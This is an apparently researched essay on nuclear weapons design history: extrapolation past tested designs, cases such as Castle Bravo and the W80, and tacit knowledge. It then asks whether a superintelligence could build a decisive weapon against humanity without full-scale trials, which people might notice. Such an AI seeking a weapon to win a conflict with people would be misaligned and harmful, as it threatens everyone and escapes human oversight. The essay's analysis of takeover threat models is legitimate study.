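Designers trust a code more for interpolation (predicting a result between ones they have measured) than for extrapolation (predicting a result outside that range). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012) explains that during the testing era, designers could use models fitted to tests to predict how similar weapons would perform, but needed more tests for different types or conditions.

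A simple case shows how quickly extrapolation can become less accurate. Suppose that a code needs a correction factor, and that this factor changes along a gentle curve as designers vary one feature of a weapon. They have tested designs with two values of the feature, $a$ and $b$, and draw a straight line through the two factors they measured. If the real curve is a parabola whose steepness changes at a constant rate $K$, the error for a design with the value $x$ is

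$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}K\,|(x-a)(x-b)|.$$

The table compares this error at several points with the largest error between the two tests.

| Position of the new design | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Midway between the two tested designs | 1 |
| Beyond one of them by half the distance between them | 3 |
| Beyond one of them by the full distance | 8 |
| Beyond one of them by twice the distance | 24 |

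Real weapons are less predictable than this smooth curve. If a primary becomes slightly too weak to ignite the secondary, the yield falls sharply, and tests with a strong enough primary may give no warning of the drop. Weapons also vary in many ways at once. A new warhead may have a familiar size and yield but contain a material or combination of parts that earlier tests did not cover. Designers may not know which differences matter, as the W52's change of explosive showed.

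The laboratories can't avoid extrapolation entirely. The National Academies note that the government also wants to know how well foreign weapons or improvised nuclear devices might work, and American designers may never have tested anything like them. An uncertain prediction can still be useful here, because officials can prepare for a range of yields, but a military that intends to rely on its own new warhead needs a more dependable one.

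The United States accepts only small departures from tested designs in its own arsenal. It relies on computer codes and laboratory experiments to judge ageing parts and replacement materials, and it is beginning to do so for new warheads within the range of tested designs. Miller considers this approach valid as long as changes are "well grounded" in past tests and the margins are sufficient. The National Academies conclude that the laboratories would need more computing power and codes that are more predictive to assess a design with little or no testing history.

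## Did the surprises come from missing data or from missing reasoning?

Designers who go beyond the weapons they have tested can be wrong because they lack a fact that only a measurement can supply, or because they have all the facts but fail to see what follows from them. Better reasoning from the same facts would have prevented only the second kind of error.

### What would have prevented each surprise

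The table sorts the main cases by the smallest step that would probably have prevented the surprise at the time. A "measurement" is one that nobody had made but that did not require exploding the weapon. An "inference" is a conclusion people could have drawn from known facts.

| Surprise | What would probably have prevented it | How certain the placing is |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-240's fission rate, 1944 | A measurement | Firm: a laboratory measurement did reveal it |
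| Xenon-135 at Hanford, 1944 | A measurement | Fairly firm: Wheeler had foreseen the kind of problem but not its size |
| Contaminated ships at Bikini, 1946 | A measurement | Doubtful: it would have taken separate trials of the mist and of how fission products stick to ships |
| Ruth's low yield, 1953 | A measurement | Doubtful: Los Alamos had already judged the concept a poor one |
| Ray's low yield, 1953 | An inference | Firm: the nearly identical Ruth had just failed |
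| Bravo's fallout on inhabited atolls, 1954 | An inference | Fairly firm: analysts corrected the forecast within a week, using the same method |
| Starfish Prime's electromagnetic pulse, 1962 | An inference | Fairly firm: physicists had known all the processes for decades |
| Koon's failure, 1954 | An inference | Doubtful: it may have taken a larger computation |
| Pascal-A's high yield, 1957 | A larger computation | Fairly firm: the lopsided motion was too much for the computers of the day |
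| Failure of laser fusion to ignite by 2012 | A larger computation | Doubtful: physicists also needed new experiments |
| W80's failure in the cold, about 1980 | Nothing short of the explosion | Fairly firm: calculations and non-nuclear tests at the same temperature gave no warning |
| Low yields of the W84 and the rebuilt W68 | Nothing short of the explosion | Doubtful: designers could not explain them |
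| Low yields of the W52 and of aged W45 and B43 weapons | Nothing short of the explosion | Doubtful: public accounts do not fully explain them |
| Bravo's yield, 1954 | Unknown, perhaps a measurement | Very doubtful: the usual explanation is probably wrong |

Bravo's yield is the hardest surprise to classify. The usual explanation is that measurements were missing, but Bates and Chadwick reject this and can only speculate that the equations of state were wrong. If so, the explosion may have been the only way to discover the error, because laboratories in 1954 could not reach the pressures involved.

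Even the neglect of lithium-7, which probably mattered little, was only partly due to missing data. In January 1953 two physicists published the sphere method that Thomas later used to estimate lithium-7's cross section, and the same year a Los Alamos report described the neutrons it emits when hit by 14 MeV neutrons.

Hindsight makes the inferences look easier than they were. Longmire had real pulses to work from when he explained the electromagnetic pulse in 1964, whereas a theorist in 1961 would first have had to think of the question. Bravo's fallout forecasters would have had to doubt a theory about the stratosphere that many experts accepted, and then repeat a calculation they already knew how to do.

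Some placings also depend on the computers available at the time. With a modern computer, designers would probably have anticipated the Pascal-A result and might be able to explain the W80's failure. The table also leaves out surprises that good reasoning prevented. For example, Los Alamos didn't build the Classical Super because calculations indicated that it would fail.

### Errors in the data that cancelled

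The early estimates of critical mass used fission cross sections that were too high and a number of neutrons per fission that was too low. The estimates were nearly right only because of what Mark Chadwick calls "a lucky coincidence of canceling errors".

These errors can cancel because the growth of a chain reaction depends on both quantities at once. If each fission releases $\nu$ neutrons on average, one of them has to replace the neutron that caused the fission, and the rest are surplus. For a fission cross section $\sigma$, the tendency of the chain to grow depends roughly on

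$$\sigma(\nu - 1).$$

Suppose that experimenters overestimate the cross section $\sigma$ by 25% and underestimate the surplus $\nu - 1$ by 20%. The errors cancel, since $1.25 \times 0.80 = 1.00$, and the prediction is exactly right. If the experimenters then correct only the cross section, the product falls to 0.80, and the prediction gets worse even though the data have improved.

Partial corrections like this may help to explain the wartime swings in estimates of critical mass. According to Chadwick, the estimates changed drastically as new measurements came in, and the scientists were elated when the amount of material they needed fell and depressed when it rose.

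The errors also cancel only in quantities that depend on the product. The average distance a neutron travels before causing a fission depends on $\sigma$ alone, so in the invented example the predicted distance would be 20% too short. Designers who trusted their data because one prediction was accurate could therefore be wrong about another quantity or device.

Comparing measurements with one another can reveal some errors but not those they all share. Wartime experimenters often measured a cross section by comparing it with that of uranium-235 fission, which they knew best. In 1944 Los Alamos used this method to measure a peak of 0.23 barns for neutron reactions in natural lithium. By 1946 better measurements had lowered the uranium value, which reduced the lithium figure to 0.21 barns. Any error in the uranium value affected every cross section measured this way, so a theorist who checked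 those cross sections only against each other would not have found it.

Physicists could still be justifiably confident about some questions. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two visiting American scientists that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99% chance of producing an explosion. Estimates of the fission cross section varied widely, but physicists could predict whether a bomb would explode at all even if those estimates contained large errors. They needed much better data to predict its yield.

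### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

One wartime question had to be answered by calculation, because a test could have destroyed the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller raised the fear that a fission bomb might start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*). In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the full argument against this possibility, probably along the lines of the wartime calculation by Bethe and Konopinski.

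They compared two rates. Nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which heats the air around them. But electrons in very hot air lose energy as radiation, which escapes because the air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it, so the physicists calculated a safety factor,

$$S = \frac{\text{energy lost}}{\text{energy gained}},$$

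for each temperature. As long as $S$ is greater than 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so in their most cautious calculation the physicists assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched. This gave a cross section of about 2 barns, whereas measured cross sections for neutrons hitting nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn. The physicists also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 MeV, the energy of one of the most powerful reactions they thought likely, and that all of this energy stayed where it could heat the air.

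Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest safety factor, about 1.6, applied at roughly a hundred billion degrees, and the margin was much larger at lower temperatures. A bomb would also have had to heat a sphere of air nearly 60 metres in radius to that temperature, because the fast particles that kept the reaction going would escape from a smaller one. This would have taken roughly a million times the energy that Trinity released. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists as adding that in such a large volume, collisions between electrons and radiation would remove even more energy.

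The 1946 report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that a bomb was unlikely to ignite the air, but left a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two Livermore physicists confirmed the conclusion with better calculations. They found that even the oceans could ignite only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium as they do and the bomb yielded 20 million megatons.

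This calculation succeeded with poor data because the physicists only had to show that one quantity was larger than another. Whenever they were unsure of a number, they could choose the most dangerous plausible value. A designer who needs a particular yield can't do this, because an error in either direction makes the prediction wrong. Safety margins also work only if they cover the right process, and those in Bravo's fallout forecast did not.

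### The chance that an argument is flawed

How much should an error that nobody has noticed reduce confidence in a calculation? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

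Suppose that designers calculate a 1% risk that their bomb will fail. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that their model is wrong, and that if it is, the bomb has a 50% chance of failing. The total risk is

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.059,$$

or about 6%. Most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Halving the calculated risk would reduce the total only to about 5.5%, whereas halving the chance of a wrong model would reduce it to about 3.5%.

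Ord and colleagues focused mainly on disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. In their example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if the report is flawed, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to court cases about dangerous experiments. It cites a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was below $10^{-40}$, a figure far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any such estimate.

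An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory. The estimate was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. To show how small risks of error add up, they use a safety study of an American accelerator, whose argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out. Two other researchers found a flaw in the safety argument after the accelerator had been running for five years.

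Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo. They write that its designers neglected the "decay" of lithium-7, which supplied most of the explosion's energy. Bates and Chadwick reject this account, and lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when something hits it. Bravo still shows that experts can miss a large error in a serious calculation, but nobody knows whether the error was in the model. Bravo also supports the general warning in an unintended way, since physicists and historians accepted a mistaken explanation of the test for decades.

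One objection is that an unnoticed error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but reply that when a calculated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, if designers calculate a 99% chance of success, doubt about their argument should usually lower that estimate. But if they give a bold design only a 50% chance of working, a flaw in their model might mean its real chances are better.

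A more practical difficulty is that people can only guess how likely a model is to be wrong, and how likely a bad outcome would be if it were. If the designers in the example above put these chances at 2% and 20%, the total risk is about 1.4% instead of 6%. Independent checks can justify a lower guess, because two separate arguments are unlikely to fail together.

### Knowledge that comes from practice

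Designers may also know things that they have never written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that such tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They define it, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it through practice or from someone who already has it, as when learning to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi reason that if all the experienced designers died without training successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes this loss of skill among the things that could make disarmament hard to reverse.

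*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, summarises their evidence. Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing a bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Trinity bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The American designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that even the best weapons codes did not replace human judgement.

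Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds that the American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 people with that level of judgement. Dennis also notes that Livermore's first two devices fizzled, although its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down.

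Much of this evidence has other explanations. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so the four years don't measure how long its designers needed to learn. Experienced designers might also have failed with the hydride that Livermore chose. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had a reason to stress judgement, since relying on it made them hard to replace.

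The participants in the Nth Country Experiment designed a plausible fission bomb without training in weapons work. But they never had to build it, and tacit knowledge may matter most in manufacturing. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but probably doesn't stop it.

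Tacit knowledge can also become explicit. Dennis's example is a standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" but which laboratories can now carry out with a machine they buy. Similarly, weapons designers needed judgement for decades to choose the adjustable factor that made their codes balance energy correctly, until Hurricane's team replaced the factor with a physical model. The phrase "and perhaps cannot be" in the definition is therefore important, because unwritten knowledge is far easier to recover if someone could have written it down.

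Inexperience explains only a few of the surprises in the table. With more experience, Livermore might have avoided the failures of Ruth and Ray. But the designers of Bravo, Pascal-A and the W80 worked at Los Alamos, the most experienced weapons laboratory in the world.

### Reasoning alone and experiment alone

Even a perfect reasoner could not have foreseen everything, which is why the table contains more than inferences and computations. Plutonium-240 is the clearest example. In 1943, such a reasoner could have expected the isotope to form and to fission spontaneously, but the known facts fit a very wide range of fission rates, and reasoning alone could not narrow it. The reasoner would have given a wide range and would not have been surprised by the actual rate, but still would not have known whether a plutonium gun would work.

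Reasoning could also settle questions without a test. Nobody needed the Ray test to learn that the hydride was a poor choice, and physicists correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, though they could not test this. The central idea of the two-stage hydrogen bomb came from reasoning too. Explosions sometimes revealed an error but not its cause, as with Bravo's yield and the energy balance problem.

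Seven of the classifications in the table are firm or fairly firm. Three of these surprises called for an inference, two for a measurement, one for a larger computation and one for the explosion itself, so in principle people could have avoided six of the seven without exploding a complete weapon. This count overstates how much reasoning could have revealed about the weapons themselves, because fallout and the electromagnetic pulse are effects outside the bomb, and xenon-135 affected a reactor.

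Apart from the seven doubtful entries, only plutonium-240, Ray, Pascal-A and the W80 concern how a weapon itself performs, and each falls into a different category. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often reasoning would have been enough. Five of the doubtful entries also concern weapon performance, so better information about their causes could shift the balance either way.

Even when scientists needed a measurement, they often used reasoning to decide which one to make. Segrè counted fissions in plutonium because physicists had already worked out that spontaneous fission could ruin a gun bomb. The W80 is a harder case, because its designers had already checked the effects of cold and found nothing wrong. A better thinker might have distrusted those results, but would have needed a reason to doubt them more than the many other reassuring results that turned out to be right.

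## Could a superintelligence design new weapons without full-scale trials?

A superintelligence would reason better than the people who misjudged Bravo's fallout or tested Ray after Ruth had fizzled. Researchers disagree about whether better reasoning would let it produce a decisive new weapon that works the first time it is used. If it couldn't, it would need trials, which take time and which people might notice.

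Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, thinks it could quickly win a conflict with humanity. He and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open, including whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed. Yudkowsky's usual example of a decisive technology is nanomachines, which nobody has built and which may not be feasible.

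### What the two sides disagree about

People use "without trials" to mean different things. An AI might design a weapon with no new experiments, with small experiments on materials and parts, or only after trials of the complete weapon. Critics of Yudkowsky mostly attack the idea that it would need no experiments, while he and Soares mostly defend the idea that it would need few. Both could be right. In 1944, physicists could not have worked out plutonium-240's fission rate by reasoning alone, but they could measure it in a tiny sample of plutonium without exploding anything.

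The two sides also agree on more than their tone suggests. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of the book, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI might have to run experiments to predict the physical world accurately.

Neither side has a good estimate of how much experimentation a particular weapon would take. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that researchers have thought a lot about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult specific technologies are to develop. It quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop "truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two. Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, specifying how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need to develop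 it. Its staff could think of only one public study of this kind, on energy production.

People have sometimes foreseen a technology by calculation. In 1903 the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI, which gives this example, admits to choosing ones that turned out well. Tsiolkovsky showed only that such rockets were possible, and the German engineers who built the first one to reach space still had many failed launches. Frisch and Peierls likewise concluded correctly in 1940 that a uranium bomb was possible, but they could not have predicted how a particular bomb would perform.

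### Why better reasoning might not be enough

An online essay, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, argues that an AI may learn far more than people can from a little data, but still needs some. Electronics engineers can often design a circuit board that works the first time because they build it from chips whose behaviour other people have already measured. Nobody has similarly well-understood parts for nanomachines. The essay concludes that an AI would need good laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports of how the prototypes failed, so people could delay it by years if they chose to.

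Nuclear history supports the point about missing data, since nobody in 1954 could measure how materials behave at the pressures inside a hydrogen bomb. The essay's author makes the same point about particle accelerators in a reply to a reader. Physicists need accelerators because they cannot learn how matter behaves at very high energies from noise in other measurements.

One might answer that physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, so a superintelligence could calculate the missing data. The difficulty is the cost of the calculation. To describe $N$ electrons exactly, a computer has to store a number for every combination of positions they could occupy. If it allows $K$ positions along each of the three dimensions of space, it needs

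$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten positions in each direction, the computer would have to store $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular one tracks the overall density of the electrons instead of every combination of their positions, and its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons. The computing time of a more accurate method grows with roughly the fourth power. Ten times as many electrons take 1,000 times as long with the first method and 10,000 times as long with the second. Even the second can be wrong by several percent about simple crystals. A cleverer physicist might find a better approximation, but nobody can assume that a fast and accurate one exists for every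 problem.

This is a strong argument against simulating everything exactly, but a weaker one against design, because designers rarely need an exact answer. A commenter on the nanobot essay points out that designers can check a fast method against one that takes more computation, or against the many published measurements. They can also simulate only the basic parts in detail and use simpler rules for how the parts combine, as circuit designers do with transistors. Nuclear designers take similar shortcuts, but they can calibrate their codes against records of past explosions, and the designer of a new kind of weapon would have no such records.

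Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, treats the shortage of data as a problem separate from intelligence. He argues that even a huge improvement in how much AI systems learn from each example, which developers often hope for, is worthless if there are no relevant examples, and he thinks this is true of most tasks outside programming. He adds that AIs confined to a data centre could not replace the missing data with simulations, because they could not tell whether their simulated success was real.

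Reed's best examples concern people, such as closing a business deal or choosing the drone that would most help an army. Such results depend on preferences and reactions that nobody has recorded. Physics is easier to simulate, because matter follows known laws and researchers can check a simulation against old measurements. But the danger he describes can arise in physics too, as it did in Livermore's early forecasts of laser fusion.

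Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of "diminishing returns to intelligence". In an interview quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. The post attributes his doubt to the need to test theories by experiment. If he is right, even the most capable AI imaginable might have to wait for much the same experimental results as a large team of excellent scientists.

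### Why fewer experiments might be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Similarly, if thinking took up two-thirds of research time and experiments the rest, faster thinking alone could not make research more than three times as fast.

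Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this comparison is too pessimistic because better thinking also reduces the need for experiments. A good reasoner may find that earlier observations already contain the answer, think of a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests at once. If several theories remain possible, it may design something that works under all of them. They add that people put more effort into prediction when trials are impractical. Engineers release software half-finished and repair it later, but they check space probes with great care because they can't easily fix a mistake after launch.

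Their main historical example is Einstein's theory of general relativity, which astronomers tested in May 1919 by measuring how the sun bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares say this took eight years, though Einstein did not complete the theory until November 1915. They argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait, because the theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

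Mercury's orbit is a good example of underused evidence, but an unusually easy one. Astronomers had measured the orbit precisely, and Einstein's theory had no number he could adjust to fit the drift. The theory of spontaneous fission was far less definite, and before 1944 nobody had a measurement of plutonium-240 to compare it with.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its scientists kept improving their methods and equipment. The project shows that people can speed up a very large number of measurements, but not that they can skip them, since the scientists still had to read the genome.

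Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think human experience makes experiments look more necessary than they are. A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that people have to check their ideas against the world constantly because they make so many mistakes in reasoning. On this view, a mind that made far fewer mistakes could safely follow much longer arguments and combine many weak clues into a firm conclusion. The commenter was unsure how much this would reduce the need for experiments, and would not have taken either side of an even bet on whether a superintelligence could design working nanomachines without any experiments of its own.

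A designer with better judgement and unlimited patience might have anticipated several nuclear surprises, including Bravo's fallout and the electromagnetic pulse, from what physicists already knew.

In a reply beneath the nanobot essay, Yudkowsky points to protein folding. He says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out how a protein folds into its three-dimensional shape. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program far less capable than a superintelligence, accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins. Anyone who had called the problem hopeless because the physics was too complicated would have been wrong.

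AlphaFold's success is a reason to distrust arguments from complexity, but it depended on experimental data. Its developers trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures measured over several decades. Other commenters note that it still makes mistakes, especially with some kinds of structure, and that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know everything the protein does. AlphaFold therefore works best on proteins similar to ones people have studied, much as a weapons code works best for designs close to tested ones.

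Yudkowsky also argues that a designer doesn't have to predict how every protein folds, because it can choose the ones whose behaviour is easiest to predict. This argument doesn't depend on AlphaFold's data.

### Margins and proven means

The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology, describes this kind of choice in a passage of *Radical Abundance* that a commenter on the nanobot essay quotes. Nobody can calculate the exact path of a billiard ball through a long chain of collisions, because each collision magnifies earlier errors. Nobody can calculate the swirls of water in a pipe either, but the pipe still delivers water reliably because its function doesn't depend on them. Engineers don't fully understand how cracks grow in aluminium, but aircraft wings rarely break because engineers make them stronger than the calculations require.

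Little Boy had a generous margin of this kind, and so did the Hanford reactor, which survived a problem its engineers had not foreseen.

Trinity and Ivy Mike also support the case for fewer trials, because each was the first test of a new kind of device, and both devices worked. Both tests followed years of measurements on materials and parts, and Mike's designers could also draw on earlier nuclear tests. The two successes are good evidence that a complete trial is sometimes unnecessary, but they don't show at all that a designer can do without experiments.

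Other first attempts, such as Britain's first two-stage bomb and Livermore's Koon, failed. Margins don't always help, because they may guard against the wrong danger, as in Bravo's fallout forecast. They also add size and cost, so a demanding goal limits how much margin a designer can add.

An AI that wanted a reliable weapon would have good reason to prefer a kind that people had already tested, as South Africa's designers did. It would need a new design only if existing weapons could not achieve its aim. The more its plan depended on something nobody had done before, the less it could rely on existing data.

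People also get complicated things right at the first attempt when they can practise on something similar. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. Engineers had learned enough in less dangerous settings to be confident before the landing, and two months earlier a crew had flown the lunar module close to the moon's surface. How well this works depends on how closely the rehearsal resembles the event, and the W80's non-nuclear tests in the cold did not resemble a real detonation closely enough.

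### Ten novel parts

A simple calculation shows why novelty is risky even for a very good designer. Suppose that a weapon has ten novel parts, that each has a 90% chance of working, and that the parts fail independently of one another. These numbers are invented. If the weapon works only when all ten parts do, its chance of success is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

The designer can be confident in every part and should still expect the whole to fail.

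Making several attempts improves the odds. If the designer builds three such weapons and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^3 \approx 0.72.$$

But the attempts may share an error. If one mistaken belief about a material would ruin all three, then building three is no better than building one. In general, suppose that $s$ of the ten parts would fail in all three weapons or in none, and that the others fail independently each time. The chance that at least one weapon works is then

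$$0.9^{s}\left[1 - \left(1 - 0.9^{10-s}\right)^3\right].$$

| Parts whose faults all three weapons share | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 10 | 35% |

Nuclear designers made shared errors, such as the misjudgement about ageing that affected seven types of American weapon. Mike's fallback, King, gave better protection against such errors because it did not depend on the two-stage principle.

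Repeated attempts are also an inefficient remedy. The next table compares them with other changes to the same imaginary weapon.

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Three independent attempts | 72% |
| Three novel parts instead of ten | 73% |
| Small experiments that make each part 99% likely to work | 90% |
| An independent backup for each part | 90% |

Replacing seven of the novel parts with proven ones helps as much as adding two extra weapons. Testing the parts separately helps even more, which is why small experiments can replace many large ones. In theory, the backups work equally well, but only if they rely on different principles from the original parts, because two parts based on the same wrong theory will fail together.

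Parts of a real device don't fail independently, so the calculation can understate the chance that a single weapon works. If one misunderstanding would ruin several parts at once, the failures are concentrated in fewer cases, and the chance that everything works is higher than 35%. If all ten parts always failed together, it would be 90%. A shared error of this kind would still make repeated attempts useless.

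The calculation also assumes that parts which work separately will work together, which only a trial of the complete device can fully check.

Better reasoning would help a designer estimate its chances of success. A superintelligence that correctly estimated a 35% chance would not be surprised by a failure, but it would still fail about two times in three. If failure would have serious consequences, the estimate would give it a reason to experiment first or choose something else.

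### What recent AI systems can calculate

AI systems have become very good at the calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with a computer and internet access, solved 49 at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Without web search, it and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each solved 46.

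During grading, several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but when the experts checked, they found that Astra was correct and the errors were in their own solutions. This is direct evidence that people depend on trials partly because they make mistakes in reasoning, at least for problems of this size.

Other tests of standard calculations had similar results. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematics behind particle physics, and the strongest models scored above 95%. Scores were lower in *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked five models to work out what follows when the conditions of a published theory change. Without outside material, the models completely solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. The scores are not directly comparable,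 because *PHYRD* graded the steps of each solution as well as the result. But a designer who departs from a tested weapon faces the same kind of task as in *PHYRD*, and the models made conceptual errors there even when they had tools.

The need for skilled calculation is therefore becoming less of a limit on design. AI's skill would have helped most with surprises such as Pascal-A, where designers knew the physics but could not do the computation. AI can write better programs and find better methods, but it still needs enough computing power to run them, and simulating electrons still takes a lot.

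None of this supplies missing data. Chandra and colleagues chose well-defined problems that a physicist could solve with known techniques and without new measurements. Astra could have calculated Thin Man's chance of predetonation in moments, but only after someone had measured plutonium-240's fission rate.

The one problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. The solver had to reason backwards from a result to its cause, much as weapon designers do when they diagnose a fizzle. However, a single failure is weak evidence of how good AI is at such problems in general, and this problem was also worded slightly imprecisely.

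Chandra and colleagues stress that a precise calculation comes late in research. Someone first has to choose a theory, ask a useful question of it, and turn that question into something a person or machine can calculate. They find current AI systems poor at judging which problems are interesting and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. They base this on their own experience and say it isn't a forecast of what later systems will do. In weapons work, asking the right question was often the hard part, as it was for Bravo's fallout forecasters.

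A superintelligence would presumably ask better questions than people or current AI. The main uncertainty about its reasoning is how much better those questions would be, and success at well-defined calculations doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

All the designers in the nuclear record were human, so it can't show what a much better mind would have inferred. A surprise seems to have needed an explosion to reveal it if nobody has found another way to predict it, even afterwards. But the data may have held clues to some of these surprises that people still haven't noticed, possibly including the W80's failure in the cold. The record therefore gives only a lower limit on what reasoning could have achieved, and nobody knows how far a superintelligence would exceed it.

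Nuclear weapons are also unusually sensitive to small errors. Most machines are less sensitive, so a designer with equally good data could predict their behavior better, and they may need fewer trials than the nuclear record suggests. More trials may be needed for technologies that depend on living things, which vary from one individual to the next and which scientists understand less well than metals and neutrons.

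Small experiments were an especially poor substitute for full-scale tests of nuclear weapons, because no laboratory of the time could reproduce the conditions inside an exploding bomb. For other technologies, small experiments can be much closer to full-scale tests. Engineers can run a complete program as easily as a part of it, and can often test a small machine under the conditions in which it will operate. A designer in such a field might still need many trials, but each would be cheaper and faster than a nuclear test.

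Design was also only part of the work. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on the plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and Los Alamos finished designing its gun bomb before it had enough uranium for one. A perfect design would have saved the laboratory some experiments but would not have made the plants run sooner. An AI that could skip every trial would still have to build any factories and obtain any scarce materials a new weapon needed.

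How reliable a weapon must be also depends on its purpose. A government that mainly wants to influence other governments, as South Africa did, can accept a substantial chance of failure. An AI that staked everything on a single attempt would need much greater reliability, unless it was willing to gamble or thought waiting was riskier.

Finally, a decisive weapon has to work against people who respond to it. Reed describes spending weeks preparing for a complicated board game and finding the plan useless within minutes, because the other players did not behave as expected. Human reactions are harder to calculate than the behaviour of metals, and they change once people know they are under attack. Little can be learned about this from the nuclear tests, because nobody at the desert and lagoon test sites was trying to make the weapons fail.
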